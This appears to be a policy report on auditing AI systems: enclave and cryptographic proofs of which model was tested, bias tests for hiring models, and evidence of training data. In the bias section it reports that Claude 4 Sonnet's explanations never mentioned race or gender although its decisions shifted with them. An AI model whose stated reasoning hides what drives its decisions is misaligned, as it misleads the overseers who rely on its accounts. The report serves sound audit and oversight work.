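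*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case in which a provider swaps the model for only a small share of requests. The auditor collects answers from the service and uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model was to write them. This requires the model's parameters, which are public for open models but not for most leading ones. The auditor also has to allow for the range of legitimate settings that honest providers use to run the same model.

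A regulator could instead record a cryptographic hash of the audited model, which is a short code computed from the model's file that changes if even one parameter changes. But the company computes the hash of whatever is running in its data centre, so the regulator has to trust the company to report it truthfully. Trusted hardware, such as a secure enclave, can remove much of the need for that trust. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's operator can't read it, and it can sign a statement of which software it is running.

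*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit procedure that uses such enclaves. The provider and the auditor each send encrypted files to the enclave, which runs the test and signs a record of the result and the hashes of the model, test code and test data. The record goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks the model's hash against the log, refuses to run a model that doesn't match, and sends the customer a signed confirmation with the answer.

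The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors, because the enclaves they used did not support AI chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an AI chip without an enclave. Their own figure of 21.7 times covers only the switch from an AI chip to an ordinary processor, before the cost of the enclave. They expected an enclave on a suitable AI chip to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

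Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, from 58.9% of questions correct to 51.4%. An audit of a compressed copy therefore only approximates an audit of the original, and a regulator should insist on testing the version that customers get.

### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Developers want to protect their models' parameters, but auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. Once a developer has seen the questions, those questions can leak into training data, even by accident, and spoil the test for the next model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposals for deeper access protect only the developer. Some even require the developer to read and approve the auditor's code.

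An enclave can keep a developer's model and an evaluator's questions secret from each other. Anthropic and the UK institute tried this with GPT-2, a small, older model, and a set of biology questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), both were already public, so no secrets were at risk, and the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was set up. It was still unknown in March 2025 whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025).

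In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) have since tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on questions that no model had seen, drawn from the unpublished reserve of the AILuminate benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

The procedure depends on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the list of hashes with a key derived from that secret. Google and the auditor each compare the hashes with those of the software they expect, and send their encrypted files only if they match. Both must approve the code before it runs. If a party wants to hide part of its code, the enclave can check that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out. The auditor receives the results, and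 then the enclave shuts down.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of this ideal in several ways. Gemini relies on some of Google's proprietary software, so the auditor could not inspect all the code. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published source, and Google's own services signed and verified the chip's report. The guarantee also assumes that the cloud operator, which in this case was the company under test, won't collude with the chip maker. A regulator that suspected Google of cheating would want the enclave on someone else's cloud and a verification service that Google doesn't run.

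Trask and colleagues put the extra computing needed at less than 5%, citing a 2023 article by the chip maker Nvidia. They say legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Standard contracts and a shared set of reviewed software would therefore help more than faster enclaves. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many chips working together, so size is still a limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that could also prove that a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training.

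Secret questions, like secret methods, are a poor basis for a fine. To address this, the auditor could disclose the questions to the company or a court after the test and then stop using them. Each contested case would use up a set of questions, so a regulator would need a steady supply of new ones.

### Proofs that don't rely on the chip maker

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a code that fixes the parameters without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the given question. An inspector can check the proof without running the model. Because the proof covers only the calculation, it can't show that the questions were good or that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

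These proofs used to be too slow for a realistic audit. An earlier system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper's method takes milliseconds because it checks only a sample of the calculation, but it must reveal the parameters used in that sample.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the whole calculation for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Proving the calculation for a text of 4,096 tokens takes one chip 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, an authority would have the resources for an audit with 3,000 answers of this length. The audit would cost about $190 and take 77 hours on one chip. The proofs would fill nearly 400 gigabytes, and an ordinary processor core would need about 16 hours to check them.

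Sable has two limitations. The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and this version picks the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. Unless the provider served this version to its customers, the audit would cover a different model from the one they use. Each proof also reveals a little about the model's parameters. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model completely, and seven audits of 3,000 answers each would produce more than that.

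According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides a model's parameters. It has handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. By default, each proof confirms one token following a 1,024-token passage. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

| Method | Largest model tried | Cost | Main weakness |
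|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an AI chip | Slow; trust in the hardware maker |
| Enclave on an AI chip | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not public | Under 5% extra computing, by Nvidia's figure | Trust in the chip makers and, in the pilot, in Google |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 6.4 cents and 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | Gradually reveals the parameters |
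| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second on one chip | Confirms one token per passage by default |

For open models, whose parameters are already public, a regulator could use Sable's kind of proof now if the provider agreed to serve the whole-number version. For closed models, enclaves are closer to practical use because they can run the developer's existing software almost unchanged. Developers can still reasonably object that an enclave might have an undiscovered flaw, but this objection is much weaker than the one they had when the only alternative to black-box testing was giving an outsider a copy of the model.

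## Tests for bias and how far they can be trusted

A regulator that can prove which model it tested still has to decide what counts as a biased result. For hiring software, the usual measures are the impact ratio, equal error rates and calibration. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, a product generally can't have both calibration and equal error rates.

### The size of a gap and the strength of the evidence

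Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 30 of 150 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for group B is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

Under US guidance, a ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact if the gap is also statistically significant. The usual test, which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, set out, starts from the rate for both groups together. The tool selected 90 of 350 applicants, so this pooled rate p is 0.257, and:

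z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(p(1 − p)(1/200 + 1/150)) = 0.10 / 0.047 = 2.1

If the tool treated the groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance only about one time in 20. The tool therefore fails both tests.

With a tenth of the applicants (6 of 20 and 3 of 15), the ratio is still 0.67, but z falls to 0.7, and chance would produce a gap at least this wide about half the time. Selecting one more person from group B would raise the ratio to 0.89. An authority that looked only at the ratio would accuse many small employers because of one or two applicants. If it looked only at z, it would accuse large vendors over very small gaps, since the difference between rates of 30% and 29% is statistically significant among a million applicants, even though the ratio is 0.97.

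### Which applicants to count together

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of one vendor, pymetrics, which screened 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used their play to decide whether to recommend them. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, so the vendor passes.

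The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The 10.6% figure is corrected for the failures expected by chance across hundreds of tests; the uncorrected figure is 17.6%.

Pooling hides such gaps because a position that favours one group can cancel out a position that favours another. US discrimination guidance looks at each job, so testing each position separately is closer to the legal standard, although the guidance for New York City's bias-audit law doesn't address the difference between pooled and separate tests. Adverse impact isn't automatically unlawful in the United States, because an employer can argue that its criteria are related to the job. The records don't show whether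 the people the models recommended later did better work.

### Why a law has to choose a measure

The impact ratio ignores qualifications, and a vendor can reasonably object to that. Error rates take them into account:

false negative rate = qualified applicants rejected / all qualified applicants

false positive rate = unqualified applicants selected / all unqualified applicants

A tool has equal error rates if each of these is the same for every group. Calibration concerns the scores behind the decisions. If a tool gives an applicant a score of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of being qualified, then 80% of the people with that score should turn out to be qualified, whichever group they belong to:

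P(qualified | score = s, group = g) = s, for every score s and group g

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration doesn't depend on how anyone later uses the scores. An employer can therefore use calibrated scores and still reject far more qualified people from one group than from another.

The example below has 100 applicants in each group. The tool gives each applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the employer selects those with 0.8. The groups differ in their base rate, the share of applicants who are qualified.

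| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 32 |
| Score 0.8 (selected) | 50, of whom 40 are qualified | 20, of whom 16 are qualified |
| Score 0.2 (rejected) | 50, of whom 10 are qualified | 80, of whom 16 are qualified |
| False negative rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 16 / 32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 68 = 6% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a qualified applicant from group B is two and a half times as likely to be rejected as one from group A. The employer could try to match group A's error rates by selecting 80% of group B's qualified applicants and 20% of its unqualified ones. The employer would then select about 26 qualified and 14 unqualified people from group B, so only 65% of those selected would be qualified, against 80% in group A.

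Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, demonstrated this conflict for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Let b be a group's base rate and v the share of selected applicants who are qualified. Counting the people in each cell of the table gives:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same v and the same false negative rate but different b, their false positive rates must differ. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They compared the average score of qualified people in each group, which in the example is 0.68 for group A and 0.50 for group B. Calibrated scores can have the same average in both groups, among the qualified and also among the unqualified, only if the base rates are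 equal or the tool predicts perfectly.

A law doesn't have to require exact equality, and small differences in base rates cause only small conflicts. If 47 of group B's applicants were qualified instead of 32, calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would reject 23% of the qualified applicants, close enough to the other group's 20% for a sensible tolerance to cover the difference. With 32, the difference is too large for any reasonable tolerance. A legislator then has to decide whether it matters more that qualified people have the same chance in every group or that employers can read a score the same way for everyone. Research can inform that decision by showing the drawbacks of each choice.

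The impact ratio is the easiest of these measures to enforce, because an auditor can calculate it from the decisions alone. It is also the crudest, because it ignores who was qualified. Error rates and calibration require that information, but an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. The employer's definition of a good worker can also be biased. Each pymetrics model, for example, learned from at least 50 of the client's current employees, so it could reproduce any bias in the client's earlier hiring.

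### Changing only the name

Auditors can avoid the problem of unequal base rates by using fictional applicants. They write one application, make copies that differ only in the name or another sign of race or gender, and compare the decisions. Economists have sent such applications to employers for decades, and researchers now send them to language models.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to call each candidate for a real entry-level job. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said "yes" to only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 510 pairs or 2.1 percentage points. A large field experiment with human recruiters had found a gap of 1.6 points, also in favour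 of White names.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected the earlier bias and then brought models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, as GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names slightly and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender. But the claim about older models rests on a single model, and the experiment can't show the cause because it didn't vary the training.

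Whether gaps this small matter under the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. A 3-point gap pushes the impact ratio below 0.8 only if the favoured group's selection rate is under 15%. If that rate is 10%, a gap of just over 2 points is enough.

The best-known earlier result, from the University of Washington in 2024, found bias in the opposite direction. Language models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time, according to The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026). The Washington researchers used models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description, not chat models that answer yes or no. The 85% is also a share of comparisons and doesn't show how much better the White names did, so it can't be compared with a gap of 2 or 3 points. Citing it as the current rate of discrimination by hiring software would be a mistake.

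### How the prompt changes the result

Employers often try to prevent bias by telling a model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that four such instructions worked well in the simple tests that earlier researchers had used. They then made the tests more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. When the added details were about Meta, gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

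Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap. It came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that condition, they had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates, and removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

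The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. An inspector who read the explanations in a vendor's logs would find nothing wrong, so inspectors need to rerun applications with the signals of race or gender changed, using the employer's actual prompt.

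Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. They measured how its internal activity differed between, say, Black and White candidates, and shifted the activity for every candidate to the midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method is more promising than adding another instruction to the prompt, but it requires white-box access, which a vendor that rents a closed model doesn't have.

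### How the job and the question change it

Researchers reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 that they had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender chosen at random, and then tested how models judged them. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) says the average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the models marked down women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men, and the two effects cancelled out.

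Scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. Where fewer than 10% of workers were women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 points lower. Telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while telling them to favour women moved scores by more than 20%. Carrasco Farré concludes that audits under the AI Act should examine each occupation separately. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend examining each position separately, based on real applicants and a completely different kind of software, which strengthens the case for the recommendation.

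A model can also favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also found a pay gap. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether the prompt described an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training.

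Part of this gap came from descriptive words rather than names. The male versions contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic", because people tend to describe men and women in these ways. Keita and colleagues separated the two influences by pairing some male names with female-coded words, and some female names with male-coded words, on 300 of the résumés. In the ordinary recruiter's role, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of four models and had no significant effect in the fourth, GPT-4o-mini. Male-coded words raised it by 1.0% to 2.5% in all four. A test that swaps only names would have missed much of the gap and found no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini.

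It is debatable whether the effect of the words is discrimination. A recruiter may want someone decisive, and a phrase such as "business leader" could be relevant to the job. But if women describe themselves differently from men with the same record, or if the AI that writes their applications describes them differently, a model that sets higher pay for that style will set lower pay for women.

Testing race and gender separately can hide bias too. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues describe their 2025 finding that leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Comparing all Black applicants with all White applicants could hide that disadvantage, because it averages the results for Black men and Black women. Dividing applicants by both race and gender reveals it but leaves fewer people in each group, which weakens the evidence in the same way as cutting the 350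 applicants to 35.

Some tools keep learning after they go on sale, so one that passes a bias test may become biased later. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Princeton and Chicago had language models assign candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and told the models whether each choice had succeeded. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed, yet the models developed new biases, and were more prone to do so than people. A test before sale can't detect a bias that develops later from feedback, so tools that learn this way need repeated tests.

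### Getting data about real applicants

Swapping names requires no sensitive data because the applicants are invented. But it works only where there is a name or similar signal to swap. The pymetrics games contained no names, and the vendor tried to remove bias from every model, yet racial gaps appeared. An auditor needs to know the race of real applicants to find these gaps.

Sex and age are not special categories of data under EU law, so a vendor can compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under the ordinary data protection rules. Using data on ethnicity or any other special category requires an exception, such as Article 4a of the amended AI Act. The Commission's original proposal would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias, with "appropriate safeguards". Data protection authorities warned in January 2026 that the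 changes must not weaken people's rights, according to Mondaq. The European Parliament and Council restored the condition that the processing be "strictly necessary".

DLA Piper points out that a company has to meet every one of the safeguards. One is that no other data would do the job, so the choice of test is a legal question as well as a technical one. A vendor whose software screens résumés may have to try invented applicants first, while one whose software scores games or voices has a stronger case for using real people's data straight away.

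Even testers who are allowed to use data on race may not have enough of it. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics records hadn't stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues think this led them to underestimate the problem, because they had to leave out every position where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. The missing data could also distort the ratios in either direction if people who expect discrimination are less willing to answer.

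Auditors who lack ethnicity data sometimes infer it from names or addresses. Random errors in that inference make groups look more alike than they are. For example, the tool described earlier selected 60 of 200 people in group A and 30 of 150 in group B. If the inference puts 20% of each group in the other, the auditor's "group A" contains 160 real members of A, of whom the tool selected 48, and 30 members of B, of whom it selected 6. Its selection rate is 28.4%, and that of "group B" is 22.5%. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79 and z drops from 2.1 to 1.3, so the difference is no longer statistically significant and the tool passes.

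Mistakes that aren't random can exaggerate a gap instead. If an inference method recognises only the members of group B with the most distinctive names, and the hiring tool penalises those names, the group will look worse off than it is. An auditor can estimate the error by asking a sample of applicants which group they belong to, then correct the ratio. Inferring people's groups doesn't avoid the legal problem, though, because the EU's Court of Justice has treated data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic as sensitive too.

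Invented applicants raise a related difficulty, since a model may not interpret the signals as the auditor intended. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group from the full application, the models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognised the White versions only 8% of the time, and mostly answered that they couldn't tell. A gap between the "Black" and "White" versions may therefore be a gap between applicants with a visible background and those without one.

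Deleting sensitive information from applications won't solve these problems. In the November résumé study, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time after direct references to gender were removed. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges even when nothing else indicated race. An employer that removes names and keeps no record of ethnicity may therefore still have a biased tool, and has made the bias harder to check for.

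### What the software leaves to people

Calculating these measures requires no new research. The free programs Fairlearn (which began at Microsoft), AI Fairness 360 (from IBM) and Aequitas (from the University of Chicago) compute selection rates, impact ratios and error rates for each group. An auditor can check whether scores are calibrated by using scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, to draw a calibration curve for each group. A market surveillance authority with a table of applicants, their groups and the decisions could calculate an impact ratio within minutes.

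The user decides what goes into the table, and the programs accept any groups the user defines and any column the user says contains the "qualified" applicants, even if it holds a manager's prejudiced ratings. They can calculate one ratio for a whole vendor or one for each job. If the tool produces scores, the user also sets the cut-off for selection, and moving it can turn a pass into a failure. A vendor that makes these choices after seeing the results can try several options and report the result it prefers.

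A standard could prevent this by fixing the choices in advance, or by requiring vendors to show how much the choices affect the result. Keita and colleagues showed this for their own study by recalculating their salary gaps in 48 ways, for instance with and without the highest salaries. The gap favoured the male versions every time. An authority could ask a vendor to do the same, and treat it as a reason to investigate if a system that passed would fail under a few reasonable alternatives.

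## Tracing what a model was trained on

A bias test examines a system's decisions, but some legal duties concern the data used to train it. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. An author who has reserved it may want to know what data a developer says it used, whether the developer used a particular work, and which training data shaped a particular output. Answering each question takes different evidence, and the answer to one rarely answers another.

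A legal claim about what a model was trained on can fail for lack of evidence. Like Company, which runs web portals in Hungary, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In a non-binding opinion, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the Court to treat the questions about training as inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on those articles. He was more receptive to the questions about the chatbot's answers, since the chatbot had presumably used the articles when it searched the web.

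### What developers have to publish

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of the summary that the AI Act requires from every provider of a general-purpose model. For text, the provider picks one of three size ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It must name each "large" public dataset, one that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used in the same medium. For websites it crawled itself, it lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content (for small companies, 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower). For works it licensed directly from rightsholders, it only has to say that it has such licences and which media they cover.

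These thresholds let providers leave a lot of material unnamed. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset of 300 billion tokens, or more than two million books at about 130,000 tokens each, would not count as large. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, would be less than a tenth of that size, so the provider could describe it only in general terms.

The list of domains also leaves out sites whose content the provider got from someone else's crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that took a newspaper's articles from it has to name Common Crawl but not the newspaper. The Commission defends the limited detail by saying that the Act requires only a summary and that providers have trade secrets to protect. It recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders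 on request whether they used content from a particular domain.

Many more public summaries of training content exist now than at the start of 2026. In January, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that grew out of that work at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80, including some from all six companies. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none that the lab could find.

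The lab uses 242 questions to grade each summary for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss public model Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. A low grade doesn't prove a breach, because the scoring method treats optional fields as mandatory. Outsiders also can't compare a summary with the training data, so even one with a high grade may be false. Bria AI scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, which the template covers in very little detail.

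When enforcement began in August, no provider had listed the websites it crawled, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers that named Common Crawl didn't give the version. Each version is a dated snapshot, so a publisher that knew the date could look up whether its pages were included. Finding them there would not prove that a model was trained on them, because developers discard much of a crawl before training.

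The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but under the Commission's notice it cannot go through individual works to check whether the provider used them. The Office can also demand technical documentation, which must describe the type and provenance of the training data. The Act gives authors no right to see this documentation, so they have to go to court.

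California's law on training data similarly requires high-level summaries, not a searchable list of works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic gave general descriptions without details about particular datasets (PYMNTS, *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, 2026). A pending bill, AB 412, would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they use. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects on Techdirt that nobody could compile such a list because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable register to check against.

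That objection is a good argument against a duty to identify copyrighted works, but a much weaker one against a duty to record what the developer downloaded, because a crawler has the address of every page it copies, regardless of who owns the text.

### How reliable the licence labels are

An honest developer can still publish a false summary if the labels on its datasets are wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 1,858 datasets in 44 collections that developers commonly use for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It traced each dataset's sources, creators and licence, with guidance from legal and AI experts. On popular hosting sites, licences were missing more than 70% of the time and the error rate was above 50%, so a developer that relied on those sites often would not have known what it was allowed to do with the data.

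Correct labels would not settle the copyright question either, because a dataset's licence comes from its compiler, who may have had no right to the texts inside. The audit also describes only datasets, so it can't show which developer trained on which dataset. Still, funding could improve the labels quickly, because the obstacle is skilled labour and every user of a dataset benefits from a corrected label. People could not check a web crawl by hand, though, because it has far too many sources.

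### From a model's loss to an accusation

If the developer won't say whether it used a work, an outsider can look for traces in the model itself. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data. A language model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and training on a text tends to raise those probabilities. The tester gives the model a text of T tokens and computes its average loss:

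loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

A low loss means the model predicted the text well. To set a threshold, the tester measures the loss on other texts that the developer certainly did not use and picks the value that only 1% of them fall below. If the loss on the disputed work is below that threshold, the test flags the work as training data.

Some texts, such as a standard rental contract, are predictable whether or not the model has seen them. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that tests based on the loss alone therefore give many false positives. A better test takes the loss on the text of a reference model that never trained on it and subtracts the tested model's loss, which cancels out much of the text's difficulty. The most precise method, LiRA, needs hundreds of extra models, so nobody could afford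 to use it on a leading language model.

Early membership tests, which check whether a text was in a model's training data, seemed to work well on language models. Researchers often lacked a list of the training data, so they treated texts from before the model's cut-off date as used and later texts as unused. But later texts also mention later events, so a program can tell the two groups apart without using the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that Das and colleagues did this on several published benchmarks and beat the best results reported for membership tests. When both groups came from the same source, most tests did little better than guessing.

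Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem by controlling the training themselves. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They built 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The model from Ai2's original run was a nearly ideal reference model because it was trained on the same data without these insertions.

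Training on a new document once left a small but real trace, raising the probability of each token by about 2% on average compared with the document's unused partner. The used document scored higher than its partner in 85% of pairs. But individual documents varied so much that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the used ones, or 8.8% with a better statistic. Without a reference model, no test identified more than 1.6%.

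### Why most hits can be false

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 works, and the developer trained on 10 of them. The test flags 20% of the works used in training and 1% of the others. It therefore flags about 2 works correctly (10 × 0.20) and about 10 wrongly (990 × 0.01), so roughly five out of six flags are wrong.

In general, if a share q of the tested works was used, the test catches a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest:

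share of hits that are correct = s × q / (s × q + f × (1 − q))

The table applies this with false alarms at 1%. The two lower detection rates are those that Banaei and colleagues measured.

| Used works the test catches | Correct hits if 1% of works were used | If 10% were used | If 50% were used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 8.8% | 8% | 49% | 90% |
| 3.8% | 4% | 30% | 79% |

A hit is therefore much more convincing when other evidence already makes use likely. An author who finds a novel in a dataset that the developer has admitted using is closer to the right-hand column than one who picks a model at random. An author learns almost nothing from a miss in any column, because even the best of these tests fails to detect 80% of used works.

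Detection also depends on the kind of text. Banaei and colleagues got better results by setting a separate threshold for each source, but their test still caught only 5.5% of scientific papers, compared with 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Repetition helped more. The test caught 14% of papers that appeared twice in the training data, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, though each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Owners of widely copied works, such as syndicated news stories, therefore have a better chance of proving that a model was trained on their work, but they may find it harder to prove that the developer took the text from their own site.

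All these figures come from one small model and one stage of its training, so they may not carry over to a leading commercial model. The conditions also favored the testers, who could read the probability of every token, which developers of closed models seldom allow outsiders to do, and had a better reference model than any real claimant could get. After the model was further trained to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained.

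### Testing a whole collection

Banaei and colleagues calculate that combining the small traces from 13 matched pairs is enough to detect use of a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That risk is too high to justify a fine, but by the same calculation, reducing it to one in 1,000 would take about 31 pairs. With a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, the test needed 14 pairs instead of 13 at the 5% level. With a weaker reference, a published version of the model from before the final training stage, it needed 87.

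The unused texts have to be comparable to the texts being tested, and a larger sample doesn't correct for a mismatch. Training on some scientific papers made other scientific papers more predictable too, and this effect was larger than the effect of having seen a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A newspaper that wanted to test its archive would need similar articles that never went online, such as drafts or stories it decided not to run, and many rightsholders won't have enough of this material.

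Collection tests suit the AI Act better than tests of single works. A provider breaks the rule on summaries if it leaves out a large public dataset, from which an investigator can draw hundreds of documents. The AI Office could also ask the provider for earlier versions of the model to use as references, which an author can't do. Research funding would help, since the experiment needs to be repeated on large models and somebody has to build banks of comparable texts that no developer has used.

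For some collections, such as published test questions, a tester can use the order of the items instead of unused texts. A model that never trained on the test should not predict the questions better in their published order than in a shuffled one. The tester can compare the model's loss on the published order with its loss on 999 random shuffles. If the model never trained on the test, the chance that the published order gives the lowest loss is one in 1,000. This would help an authority that has to rely on a provider's test scores, because companies disclose little about the overlap between test questions and training data. The method works only if the developer kept the questions together and in order.

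### Planted markers and memorised passages

An author can prepare the evidence in advance by writing 1,000 random sentences of the same kind, publishing one chosen at random with the work, and keeping the other 999 secret. Later the author measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never saw the published sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that this sentence has the lowest loss. Choosing it at random ensures that it doesn't differ systematically from the others in date, subject or difficulty. Such differences weakened the early membership tests.

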